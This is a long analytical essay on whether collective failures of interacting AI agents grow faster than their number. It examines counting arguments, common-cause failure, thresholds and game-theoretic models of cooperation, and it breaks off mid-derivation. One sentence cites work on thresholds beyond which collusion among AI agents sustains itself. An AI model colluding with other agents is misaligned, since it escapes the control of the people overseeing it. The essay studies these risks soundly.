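# Whether failures grow faster than the number of interacting AI agents

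## The claim and the counting arguments behind it

An AI agent is a software system that plans steps towards a goal, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment account, observes the results and continues. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. A multi-agent system is any setting in which several agents affect one another, by exchanging messages or just by using the same resources. Companies now run agents in teams, and agents with different owners are starting to interact on shared platforms and the open internet. Some researchers expect that as more agents interact, collective failures will grow faster than the number of agents, or will appear suddenly once that number passes a critical point.

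*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of agents can fail, gives an everyday example. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant does little harm. But if the town has 20 restaurants with 30 tables each, every household has such an assistant, and the cancellations come too late for anyone else to use, the first 30 assistants take all 600 tables. Thirty households eat out, 570 tables stay empty, and the other households can't get a table.

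### What "more failures" can mean

Whether failures in this town grow faster than the number of assistants depends on what one counts. The number of failures of a stated kind in a stated period is called failure incidence.

If a failure is an evening on which the town runs out of tables, there are none with 30 households, one per evening with 31, and still only one per evening with 4,000. The number of agents harmed grows differently. With 40 households, 10 go without dinner; with 400, 370 do; and with 4,000, 3,970 do (past 600 households, some would go without even if each booked a single table). Total loss is a third measure, which adds up the spoiled evenings and the restaurants' lost revenue, and one bad evening can outweigh many mild ones. The claim can also be about a critical number of agents. This town has one, at 31, but only one household goes without dinner at that point.

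Failures grow linearly when ten times the agents bring ten times the failures, and super-linearly when they bring more than ten times the failures. A common way to express this is to write failures as proportional to N^γ, where N is the number of agents in the whole system and γ is the scaling exponent. Growth is linear when γ is 1 and super-linear when γ is above 1. If γ is 2, ten times the agents bring a hundred times the failures.

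The restaurant town shows that a measured exponent depends on which sizes are compared, and that close to a threshold it can take almost any value. Going from 40 households to 400 multiplies the number of hungry households by 37, which is an exponent of about 1.6. Going from 400 to 4,000 multiplies it by 10.7, an exponent barely above 1. Going from 31 to 310, under the same rules, gives an exponent of about 2.4.

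Population size, N, is also distinct from group size, n, the number of agents in one game or team. In 50 such towns with 100 households each, N is 5,000 and n is 100. Each evening 70 households per town go hungry, or 3,500 in all. Doubling the number of towns raises the total to 7,000, while doubling the households in each town raises it to 8,500, even though the population is 10,000 in both cases. Much of the disagreement about scaling comes from people reading evidence about n as evidence about N.

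The town is in a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting (here, booking everywhere), whatever the others do or given what they are likely to do, yet all lose if all defect. All 100 households would eat if each booked one table, but each has a 30% chance of dinner if they all book everywhere. Booking everywhere is still an equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone, because an assistant that books only one table gives up its user's choice of restaurant and gets nothing in return.

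A phase transition is a stricter concept than the town's threshold. It is an abrupt change in a system's collective state, such as water freezing, that happens when some parameter crosses a critical value, and the change is sharper in larger systems. Physicists compare systems of several sizes, a method called finite-size scaling, to tell a real transition from an accident of small numbers. *WolfSociety* (2026), a simulation study of financial agents, draws on that method to examine how much harmful participation it takes to bring down a society as it grows. Five harmful agents are 5% of a hundred but 0.5% of a thousand, so a study that keeps their number constant as the society grows tests a different question from one that keeps their share constant.

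### Who makes the claim, and how firmly

Hammond and colleagues, more than forty researchers writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argue that networks of AI agents may become much larger than networks of people, as well as faster and more densely connected, because anyone can copy software. Errors that are tolerable in one isolated agent could compound in such a network, and the arrival of new agents can push a system through a phase transition. They also cite theoretical work on learning in games in which chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents increases. Chaos here means that the path is so sensitive to starting conditions that nobody can predict it.

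The argument is about what could happen. The survey that makes it reports no known chaotic dynamics of this kind in the frontier systems of early 2025, and says that most of the risks it covers had not yet emerged. One of its small experiments paired a model trained on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles with a model trained on Indian rules, which send drivers to the opposite side. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. This shows that two agents that are each fine alone can fail together, but the experiment did not test how failures grow as the number of agents increases.

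An earlier report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, states the established part of the claim: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the institute later produced for the Australian government, adds that in open environments, where no central authority governs the agents, failures appear at the scale of whole populations. This describes where failures appear and does not imply a rate at which they grow.

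The boldest wording is in *A Criminology of Machines*, where Campedelli (2025) writes that as agent populations grow, the complexity of a system's internal dynamics "may increase exponentially" and lead to instability. The claim is hedged with "may" and appears in a list of risks, without a model or data behind it. It is true in the sense that the number of possible joint states grows exponentially. If each agent can be in one of two states, ten agents have 1,024 joint states and a hundred have about 10^30. But a joint state is not a failure, and nearly all of those states could be harmless or never occur.

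Other authors defend the critical-number version. In the model in *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), agents that collaborate become more capable as a group, and growth can run unchecked once their population passes a threshold. If that is right, passing a safety test with a small population could reveal nothing about a large one. The paper derives its result from assumptions and leaves open whether current populations are anywhere near the threshold. Jenkins's *Critical Mass* derives thresholds in population size, network density and communication bandwidth beyond which collusion among agents sustains itself.

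Experimenters have started to vary group size directly. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, find that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects scale nonlinearly with group size. Nonlinear growth can level off or reverse as well as speed up.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the most cautious statement of the claim, and probably the most representative. It states that errors can spread between agents and that agents sharing a base model or tools may fail together, but that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". The risks may grow as multi-agent systems become more common.

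What all these statements lack is a rate. When people do supply one, they usually get it by counting.

### Counting pairs

The simplest argument is that failures happen between agents, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. N agents form N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 agents, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. If every pair has the same chance of failing in a given month, the expected number of failures grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, a scaling exponent of about 2.

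*Five Fatal Assumptions* (Soundaramourty, Kilic and Chenchaiah, 2026), a paper by three Cisco engineers on why software teams underestimate AI projects, makes this argument explicitly. It counts each pair twice, because agent A handing work to agent B is a different interaction from B handing work to A. This gives N(N−1) interaction tests: 2 for two agents, 6 for three, 20 for five and 90 for ten. The count makes sense as a measure of testing work, which is the paper's subject. A team that can run only 20 tests covers every interaction in a five-agent system, 22% of those in a ten-agent system and 0.2% in a hundred-agent system. The number of faults in untested interactions could then grow roughly as the square of N.

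However, an untested interaction can cause a failure only if it takes place, which weakens the argument. If each agent deals with at most ten others, 10 agents still form 45 pairs, because each has only nine others to deal with. But 100 agents form at most 500 pairs and 1,000 agents at most 5,000, so the maximum grows linearly with the number of agents. The leading example in the Cisco paper is also sparse. In it, a supervisor agent routes tasks to ten workers, and if the workers report only to the supervisor, the system has ten links. The supervisor could call on the workers in more than three million different orders, but any one job follows only one of them.

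A limit on each agent's time has the same effect as a limit on its acquaintances. If each agent can contact any other but has time for only 20 exchanges a day, a thousand agents complete 10,000 exchanges a day, even though there are 499,500 possible pairs. If one exchange in a thousand goes wrong, a thousand agents have 10 failures a day and ten thousand agents have 100.

These cases fit one formula. If the number of contacts per agent grows as N^a and the chance that a contact fails shrinks as N^(−b), the number of failing contacts grows as N^γ, where γ = 1 + a − b. The exponent a is 1 when every agent deals with every other, and 0 when the number of contacts per agent is capped. If contacts per agent grow as the square root of N, an agent deals with 10 others in a population of 100 and about 32 in a population of 1,000. In that case a is 0.5, and γ is 1.5 if b is 0.

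People who count pairs nearly always assume, without saying so, that b is zero. It need not be, because more contacts can give agents more chances to catch each other's mistakes. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives a critical number of contacts per agent for groups searching for a solution together. Above that number, wrong hypotheses stop proliferating and the group solves its problem. In this model a denser network is safer, contrary to what pair counting would suggest. Zheng, Yang and colleagues also tested frontier language-model agents on two real tasks, debugging software configurations and discovering physical mechanisms. Agreement with the theory was mixed, partly because the agents did not always communicate with their neighbours. In a given system b could be positive, zero or negative, so it has to be measured.

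### The chance of at least one error

Another argument uses the probability that at least one of N agents errs. If each agent errs independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.01, it is 9.6% for 10 agents, 63% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000. The probability grows more slowly than the number of agents, although people quote these figures as evidence of runaway growth. The first tenfold increase in agents multiplies it by 6.6 and the next by 1.6. The expected number of errors rises from 0.1 to 1 to 10, in exact proportion to the number of agents.

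*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a preprint that adapts control patterns from biology to agent software, applies the formula to teams. In its example, three agents each write part of a software change, each part has a 10% chance of containing an error, and the change fails if any error survives. The change then fails 27.1% of the time, which is 2.71 times the failure rate of one agent. A reviewer that catches half of all errors lowers the figure to about 14.3%. Banu also proves that a team of n agents without a reviewer fails at most n times as often as one agent.

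That ceiling is an instance of the union bound, or Boole's inequality. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so for N agents with the same error rate p, it is at most Np. Banu lists independence among the assumptions of the theorem, and the exact formula does need it, but the union bound holds however the errors are correlated and however the network is laid out. If the chance of at least one error does grow super-linearly in some real system, the error rate of the individual agent must be rising as the number of agents grows.

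The probability p that an agent fails might well rise with the number of agents, N. An agent could receive more bad input from others, as in contagion. It could also find shared resources more crowded, or have less reason to contribute to a common task, as in the theory of free-riding. But each of these mechanisms has to be demonstrated, and multiplying N by a p measured on an agent working alone leaves them out.

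The any-error formula is also the most misleading when N and n are confused. Suppose 1,000 agents with p = 0.01 work in teams of ten, and a team's job fails if any member errs. On average, 9.6 of the 100 jobs fail. With teams of a hundred, an average of 6.3 of the 10 jobs fail. If all 1,000 agents work on one job, it almost surely fails, but that is only one failed job. As teams get larger, the share of jobs that fail rises, but the number of failed jobs falls.

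Total loss follows yet another pattern, rising with team size. If a failed job wastes one day's work by each member of the team, the loss is 96 agent-days with teams of ten, 634 with teams of a hundred and 1,000 with everyone on one job.

This does yield one real case of super-linear growth, which occurs when a growing team works on a single job and any one error ruins everybody's work. The expected loss is 1 agent-day for a team of 10, 63 for a team of 100 and 1,000 for a team of 1,000. Going from 10 to 100 agents multiplies the loss by 66, and going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by 16. After that the growth is linear, because the job fails every time and each additional agent adds only its own work to the loss. The pattern also requires that nobody checks or saves partial work. Some tasks meet both conditions.

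### Failing together

Unlike most groups of people, thousands of agents may run on the same model with the same instructions, so a fault in the model is a fault in all of them. When many agents fail together because they share a model, a prompt or an environment, it is called common-cause failure, and it can happen without any agent influencing another. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists "correlation failure" among agents with the same model as one of two mechanisms found in recent experiments on agent networks.

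The mathematics is short. Let each of N agents fail on a given day with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two agents, with 0 for independence and 1 for agents that always fail together. The average number of failures per day is Np, whatever ρ is. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number scatters around that average, is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

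With N = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the average is 10 failures a day. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, a typical distance from the average) is about 3, so most days have between 4 and 16 failures. With a correlation of 0.1 between agents, the standard deviation is about 32.

One simple way to get that correlation is for the agents to fail independently on nine days in ten. On the tenth, a shared condition makes them all do the same thing, so they either all fail, with probability 0.01, or all work. Out of 1,000 days, about 900 then have around ten failures each, 99 have none, and on one day all thousand agents fail. The average is still ten failures a day.

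How a common cause affects growth depends on what is counted. The average number of agents harmed per day still grows linearly. Days with at least one failure become rarer because failures bunch together. They make up 90% of days in this example, compared with practically every day if failures were independent. The worst days get worse, because the daily number of agents harmed varies more. Under independence, its standard deviation grows as the square root of N, so larger populations are steadier relative to their size. With a fixed positive correlation, the standard deviation eventually grows in proportion to N, and adding agents no longer makes the population relatively steadier.

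*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) turns this into a theorem about fleets of agents that run on one foundation model. Nagaraj and Lee are economists in the Federal Reserve system, writing in their own name. They use expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of days. If the agents' risks are independent, expected shortfall per agent falls towards the ordinary average loss as the fleet grows, but with a shared shock it stops falling at a floor above that average. Suppose a shock hits the entire fleet one day in a thousand and costs $1,000 per agent. Ignoring the agents' separate errors, the average loss is $1 per agent per day, but over the worst 1% of days it is $100 per agent per day, whether the fleet has a hundred agents or a hundred thousand.

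This result is serious because it means diversification cannot bring the loss per agent below the floor, but it does not show that losses grow faster than the number of agents. With a floor of $100 per agent, the loss over the worst days grows in proportion to the size of the fleet. The monograph's parameters are illustrative, so they do not establish how high the floor is in practice.

Two additions would make the growth super-linear. The first is a loss that rises faster than the number of agents that fail at once. If a repair crew can restore 30 agents a day, independent failures among the thousand agents will overwhelm it less than once in a million days, while the common-cause example leaves it with 1,000 broken agents about once in three years. The second comes from Nagaraj and Lee's treatment of deliberate attacks. When an attacker's prize grows with the fleet and the cost of the attack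 does not, larger fleets are more attractive targets, so the floor rises with fleet size. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack is 0.1% for a fleet of 1,000 agents and 1% for a fleet of 10,000. The expected number of agents harmed per year then rises from 1 to 100, an exponent of 2. This seems to me the best counting argument for super-linear harm, because it gives a reason for the probability to depend on N.

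### Critical numbers and ceilings

The version of the claim about sudden change has its own counting argument. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes agents that push on the same system, each by an amount below some limit, while their combined push exceeds it. Each agent's efforts help it towards its goal until the combined push reaches the limit, after which further effort does harm. If the limit is 100 and each agent contributes 2, fifty agents are safe but a fifty-first takes the total over the limit, which no test on a single agent would reveal.

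This argument assumes that the limit stays fixed as the number of agents grows. If the town builds restaurants as fast as households acquire assistants, there is no critical number. Similarly, in a network where every pair of agents has the same fixed chance of a link, say 1%, the average agent has about one link once there are a hundred agents, and around that point scattered clusters begin to merge into one large connected group. If each agent instead has a fixed number of contacts, adding agents never brings the network to that point, because the merging depends on contacts per agent, which stays the same as the network grows.

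The assumptions differ enough from one argument to the next that it helps to have them side by side.

| Argument | Growth when all else stays fixed | What super-linear or abrupt growth requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Possible pairs grow as N²; with capped contacts, actual pairs grow as N | Contacts per agent that rise with N, and a failure rate per contact that does not fall just as fast |
| At least one error | The chance levels off at 100%; expected errors grow as N | An error rate per agent that rises with N, or growing joint jobs that a single error ruins entirely |
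| Common cause | Average failures grow as N; the spread also approaches growth as N | Losses out of proportion to the number failing at once, or shocks that are likelier in larger fleets |
| Shared limit | No failure below the limit | A limit that does not grow with N |

A probability cannot exceed 100%, so any version of the claim stated as a probability can hold only over a limited range of agent numbers. Suppose a failure needs two errors on the same day, such as a faulty payment that a faulty checker then approves, and any two errors in the population are enough. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of an error each day, the chance of failure is 0.43% for 10 agents and 26% for 100, a 62-fold rise for ten times the agents. For 1,000 agents it is 99.95%, less than four times the chance for 100. A chance of 0.43% can increase at most 234-fold, so even proportional growth from ten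 agents would have to end by about 2,340 agents, and faster growth would have to end sooner. The share of agents harmed has the same ceiling, so a claim of unlimited super-linear growth only makes sense for the number of events or the total loss, which have no such ceiling.

A small change in the definition of failure can also reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose a failure requires errors by 2% of the agents on the same day, instead of two errors. For 100 agents the two definitions are the same, and the chance of failure is 26%. For 1,000 independent agents, a failure now takes 20 errors, and the chance falls to about 0.3%. Larger populations are then safer, until common causes account for most of the remaining risk. In the earlier example of agents that share a fault, everything still fails on one day in a thousand, however many agents there are.

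## The n-player Prisoner's Dilemma and related games

The counting arguments require a mechanism that makes each agent more likely to fail as the number of agents rises. An old candidate from game theory is that members of a large group have less reason to do their share of a common task. The standard model of this is the n-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In the original two-player game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate.

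For larger groups, theorists often use the linear public-goods game, whose usual rules appear in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2011). Each of n agents contributes either 1 or nothing to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor r, and every agent receives an equal share, including those that contributed nothing. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 1 and n.

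Suppose the AI agents of four companies rely on one database, and each agent can spend $1 a day on checking its entries. Every dollar of checking saves the companies $2 in total, or $0.50 each, so n is 4 and r is 2. A company whose agent spends the dollar therefore loses $0.50 by doing so, whatever the other three do. If all four agents spend it, each company saves $2 and is $1 better off than if none had.

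A contributor gets back r/n from each unit contributed, which is called the marginal per-capita return. This is below 1 whenever n exceeds r, so defecting is the best choice in a single round, whether the group has 4 agents, 64 or a million. The basic game therefore predicts that everyone defects at every group size. If 1,000 agents play in groups of 4, all 1,000 miss out on $1 each, and the same is true if they play in groups of 100. The total loss therefore doubles when the population doubles, which is a scaling exponent of 1.

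Small groups are the one exception. If r is 3, each agent in a group of two gets $1.50 back from its own dollar and so contributes, while each agent in a group of four gets back only $0.75 and defects. The critical group size is therefore r, and above it the share of agents that defect stays at 100%.

### What stays fixed as the group grows

If more companies join the database but divide a fixed amount of business among themselves, a dollar of checking still saves $2 in total. Then r stays at 2, and a contributor's own return falls from $0.50 in a group of 4 to about $0.03 in a group of 64. If every company instead uses every entry, a dollar of checking saves each company $0.50 however many there are. Then r/n stays at 0.5, and r rises from 2 to 32 as the group grows from 4 to 64.

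With r fixed, the temptation to defect grows from $0.50 to $0.97, while the loss from universal defection stays at $1 per agent. With r/n fixed, the temptation stays at $0.50, but the loss per agent rises from $1 to $31. A group of 64 then forgoes $1,984 a day, compared with $4 for a group of 4. The loss is 496 times as large for 16 times the agents, so a group's total loss grows faster than the number of agents even in the one-round game. The number of defecting agents still grows in proportion to n, but each now withholds a benefit from 63 others instead of 3.

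Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gave the classic argument that self-interested members of a large group will not act on their common interest unless somebody coerces them or offers a separate reward for taking part. People had usually assumed that they would. In Olson's model, a member will provide a collective good alone if that member's share of the group's gain exceeds the whole cost. Suppose a full audit of the database costs $100 and saves the companies $1,000 in total. With 5 equal companies, each saves $200 and would pay for the audit alone, although they still have to settle which of them does. With 20, each saves $50 and none would pay for it alone.

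This depends on keeping the group's total gain at $1,000. If the audit saves $200 for every company that uses the database, any one of a thousand companies would still gain by paying for it. Olson's claim that larger groups are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of a collective good therefore assumes that the gain per member shrinks. A second claim, that larger groups fall further short of the best amount, assumes less. A member deciding how much to buy ignores the benefit to everyone else, and a larger group has more people to ignore. Olson also considered groups whose members gain unequally. A company with half of the business saves $500 from the audit and will pay for it no matter how many small companies join, which Olson called a tendency for the small to exploit the great.

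In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) defines k as the smallest number of cooperators who do better than if nobody cooperated, even though free riders do better still. In the linear game, k agents that contribute receive rk/n each, so k is the smallest whole number larger than n/r. With r fixed at 2, k is 3 in a group of 4 agents and 33 in a group of 64. With r/n fixed at 0.5, k is 3 in both groups.

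In some of Schelling's examples k grows with n, and in others it doesn't. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough members to spread its cost, so k doesn't depend on n. In another example, a harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels operate, and owners who join a rota each sail a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 must join to keep the harbour clear, which leaves 30 of their vessels and the 10 outsiders' vessels out at any time. Each extra owner raises k by 1.5, so with 120 owners all of them must join, and with 121 even full cooperation can't keep the harbour clear. The limit of 120 owners is a true critical number, and it comes from the harbour's fixed capacity, as in Manheim's argument about a shared limit.

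A coalition of k members also has trouble defending itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that in an exchange between two people, one can respond to cheating by refusing to continue. Members of a large group who punish free riders by withholding their own contributions also harm themselves. Whether they would carry out this threat, and whether it is enough to deter free riding, depends on what happens when the game repeats.

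### Permanent retaliation

The philosopher David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people could not. He thought two could agree because each knows that if he fails to do his part, the result is "the abandoning of the whole project". Game theorists model this threat as permanent retaliation, in which everyone contributes until somebody defects, and nobody contributes from the next round on.

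Whether the threat works depends on how much agents value the future. Let δ be the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to this one, so that at δ = 0.9 a dollar next round is worth $0.90 now. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. An agent that always contributes, in a group where everyone does, earns r − 1 per round, which is worth (r − 1)/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects takes its share of the other n − 1 contributions, r(n − 1)/n, without paying, and gets nothing afterwards. Cooperation is an equilibrium if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

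δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

For r = 2 the right-hand side is (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.33 for 4 agents and 0.49 for 64, and never exceeds 0.5. So Hume's thousand neighbours need hardly more patience than 64 do. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, explains more generally that if everyone observes every action, and neither the gain from a single defection nor the value of cooperation changes much with the number of players, then the patience required for cooperation doesn't change much either.

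If r/n is fixed instead, the required patience falls as the group grows, because a larger group has more to lose. At r/n = 0.5 the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(n − 1), which is 0.33 for 4 agents and 0.016 for 64. *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) cites standard models of competing firms in which larger groups also need less patience, and concludes that theory gives no general link between group size and the patience required.

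However, if cooperation is an equilibrium, that means only that agents have no reason to defect when they expect the others to cooperate. Everyone defecting forever is also an equilibrium at every n, so each agent has to guess which equilibrium the others will play. Martínez-Martínez and Normann extend the theory of this strategic uncertainty to more than two players and find that cooperating becomes riskier as the group grows.

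In the linear game, the risk rises quickly with group size. Let δ be 0.9 and r be 2, and suppose each other agent either plays permanent retaliation or always defects. Cooperation survives the first round only if all the others play permanent retaliation. In a group of 4, contributing is worthwhile for an agent that thinks each of the others is at least 38% likely to do so. The required probability is 96.5% in a group of 64 and 99.1% in a group of 256. Martínez-Martínez and Normann also ran experiments that kept the required patience the same for all group sizes, and people still cooperated less in larger groups.

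### One mistake is enough

A bigger weakness of permanent retaliation is that a mistake triggers it just as a deliberate defection does. Suppose each agent that means to contribute fails to do so with probability ε in each round, independently of the others. The chance that a cooperating group breaks down in a given round is then 1 − (1 − ε)^n, the same as the any-error formula, but here a single error harms the whole group because everyone stops contributing. The table uses r = 2 and ε = 0.001.

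| Permanent retaliation, r = 2, ε = 0.001 | n = 4 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience required without mistakes (δ) | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.498 |
| Chance of breakdown in a round | 0.4% | 6.2% | 22.6% |
| Average rounds until breakdown | 250 | 16 | 4.4 |
| Expected agents harmed in the first round | 0.016 | 4.0 | 58 |

When the group grows 16-fold, from 4 agents to 64, the number of agents harmed in the first round rises about 250-fold, an exponent of almost exactly 2. The exponent is close to 2 because the number of agents that can make the mistake and the number harmed by it both grow in proportion to the group's size. Once breakdown is nearly certain, the growth becomes linear, as it does for the growing team whose job any single error ruins.

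The growth described above comes from larger groups. If groups instead stay at 4 agents and the population rises from 256 to 2,560, there are ten times as many groups, and the expected number of agents harmed in the first round rises from about 1 to about 10. This total grows linearly with the population size N as long as the groups are separate. Merging the original 256 agents into one group has the same effect as enlarging the teams did. Breakdowns become slightly rarer, falling from 0.26 to 0.23 per round, but the expected number of agents harmed rises from about 1 to 58.

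The super-linear pattern appears only if the observation period is short enough for many of the small groups to survive it. Over 1,000 rounds, 98% of groups of 4 break down, as do practically all larger groups. The expected number of agents harmed per group is then 3.9, 64 and 256 for groups of 4, 64 and 256, which is linear in n.

Mistakes also undermine the equilibrium, because agents have less reason to protect cooperation when a mistake may soon end it anyway. A group gets through a round without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)^n, so δ(1 − ε)^n replaces δ in the condition for permanent retaliation. With r = 2, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.9, an equilibrium that starts with cooperation is possible only in groups of up to 589 agents. In groups of 700, it is impossible even if agents value future payoffs as much as present ones.

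A group of 589 makes a mistake in 45% of rounds, so its cooperation lasts a little over two rounds on average. The critical number therefore separates groups that cooperate very briefly from groups that never start. This is a smaller change than it first appears, although it resembles the abrupt failure that some researchers expect.

### Who gets punished, and for how long

In a single round, defection is dominant regardless of monitoring or retaliation, because nobody has a chance to react. The patience condition, however, assumes that all agents notice a single defection among the n agents and then stop cooperating permanently. The quadratic growth in harm depends most on the assumption of retaliation, because retaliation turns one agent's mistake into a loss for the whole group.

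The obvious remedy is to forgive mistakes, as do the "all-or-none" strategies in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017). An agent with such a strategy contributes only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone contributed or no one did. After a mistake, the whole group defects for k rounds and then resumes contributing. Hilbe and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium if k is at least the gain from one defection divided by the gain from one round of full cooperation. In the linear game with r = 2, that ratio is 1 − 2/n, which is below 1 at every n, so one round of punishment is enough for any group size when mistakes are very rare.

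With one mistake in a thousand, a group of 64 often ends up in a punishment round even if nobody defects deliberately, so the threat of one more round is slightly too weak to deter defection. Two rounds of punishment are enough for all three group sizes in the table.

If accidental contributions during a punishment are just as likely as accidental defections, every round has the same chance of being unanimous, (1 − ε)^n. Agents that look back two rounds therefore try to cooperate in a share (1 − ε)^(2n) of all rounds. In the long run, groups of 4 lose 0.8% of their rounds to punishment, groups of 64 lose 12%, and groups of 256 lose 40%. This is far better than permanent collapse, but the average number of agents that miss out in a round is 0.03, 7.7 and 103 respectively, again close to quadratic growth. Over a long period, then, the forgiving groups have much lower losses at every size despite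 their higher exponent, which measures only how failures change with size.

A group could also forgive by tolerating some defections and punishing only when the number of defectors is suspiciously high. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove that this tolerance can't make collective punishment sustain cooperation in large groups unless the agents are extremely patient. Suppose 1,000 agents each fail 1% of the time, so that about 10 fail in a typical round. If the group punishes whenever more than 10 fail, it will punish in about 42% of rounds even if nobody cheats. If it waits until more than 20 fail, it rarely punishes by accident, but one agent's decision to cheat changes whether the group punishes in only about 0.2% of rounds, so cheating is nearly safe. As the group grows, cooperation requires agents to care so much about the future that 1 − δ is exponentially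 small in the number of players. For any group of realistic size, this amounts to a proof that Hume was right about his thousand neighbours, provided their only threat is to abandon the project.

Real groups usually have other ways to enforce cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90% of Canadian output. It monitors each member's sales, and a producer who breaks the rules may face a search, a fine or eventually the loss of the farm. The cartel therefore doesn't have to rely on members' fear that one cheat will bring it down. In the public-goods game, if only the agent that failed to contribute pays a penalty, a mistake harms one agent instead of n. With ε = 0.001, the expected number of agents punished per round is 0.004 in a group of 4 and 0.256 in a group of 256. Harm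 no longer grows quadratically and is linear in both n and N.

Targeting needs information about individuals, and the amount needed grows with the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how much a public signal reveals about who did what, and show that cooperation is impossible when this amount, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than 1 − δ. A single aggregate, such as a market price or the pollution level of a lake, carries about the same amount of information however many players there are, so it can't sustain cooperation in large groups. The information in ratings of individual sellers, on a site like eBay, grows with the number of sellers. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2014) had already shown that if the signals are noisy enough to hide what any one player did, play in a large group comes close to what it would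 be in a single round.

Random audits can sustain cooperation if each agent's chance of being audited is high enough. With r = 2 and δ = 0.9, expulsion costs an agent $9 in today's terms, the value of $1 in every later round. Defecting saves an agent almost $1 in a large group, so deterring it takes roughly a one-in-nine chance of an audit. Leaving mistakes aside, ten audits per round are enough for up to about 90 agents. A larger group needs more audits to sustain cooperation, and there is no such limit if audits increase in proportion to membership. As with the harbour, the critical number exists because something else, here the number of audits, stayed fixed as the group grew.

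Players can also target individuals by using records of past behaviour. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) studies strategies that tolerate a set number of defections on a player's record before others stop cooperating with that player. It proves that these strategies can support cooperation in an n-player public-goods game when players are long-lived and mistakes are rare. But the condition on payoffs gets stricter as n grows. If the gain from full cooperation and the loss that a cooperator risks are both set to 1, the strategies work as long as the temptation to defect is below 0.5 for two players, 0.21 for four and 0.01 for 64. They therefore work in larger groups only if temptation shrinks or the gain from cooperation grows very quickly.

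All of this assumes that every agent cooperates when it is worthwhile. If each agent has a 1% chance of always defecting, because of its instructions or a fault, then 4% of groups of 4 contain at least one such defector, compared with 47% of groups of 64 and 92% of groups of 256. Under permanent retaliation, cooperation in those groups ends after the first round. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that when players are anonymous and meet at random, even the possibility of such defectors makes cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma impossible in large populations.

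Removing anonymity doesn't always help large groups cooperate. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) proves that large populations can't sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if some members never contribute, even when the group can give monetary rewards to particular members. The defectors still enjoy the good and may do better than the average member, so rational players prefer to behave like them. Cooperation requires a punishment that leaves defectors worse off than everyone else, such as exclusion from the good.

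Anonymity also affects the result that harm is linear in N when group size is fixed, because that result requires groups that don't mix. Wolitzky's survey describes "contagion strategies" for a population that plays in random, anonymous pairs. An agent that meets a defector starts to defect against everyone, its later partners do the same, and eventually the whole population defects. The threat is effective even in large populations because the time it takes to spread grows only with the logarithm of N. But a single mistake can set off the same collapse. With 1,000 agents and a mistake rate of one in a thousand, there is a 63% chance that the collapse starts in the first round. N therefore has the same effect here that n had under permanent retaliation, even though each game has only two players.

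### When one volunteer is enough

Many tasks don't need everyone to act. If 64 agents notice that a shared service is down, one report is enough, but each agent may leave it to the others. Diekmann (1985), *Volunteer's Dilemma*, models this as a game in which everyone receives a benefit b if at least one player volunteers, and each volunteer loses a smaller amount c. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's best choice depends on what the others do, because volunteering is better only if nobody else volunteers.

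As *Let George Do It* notes, the game has a single equilibrium in which all players behave alike, and in it each volunteers with some probability. To find it, let q be the chance that a given agent stays out. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. An agent that stays out gets b unless all n − 1 others stay out too, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. Agents are willing to choose at random only if the two are equal, so q^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that nobody volunteers is q^n, or

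(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

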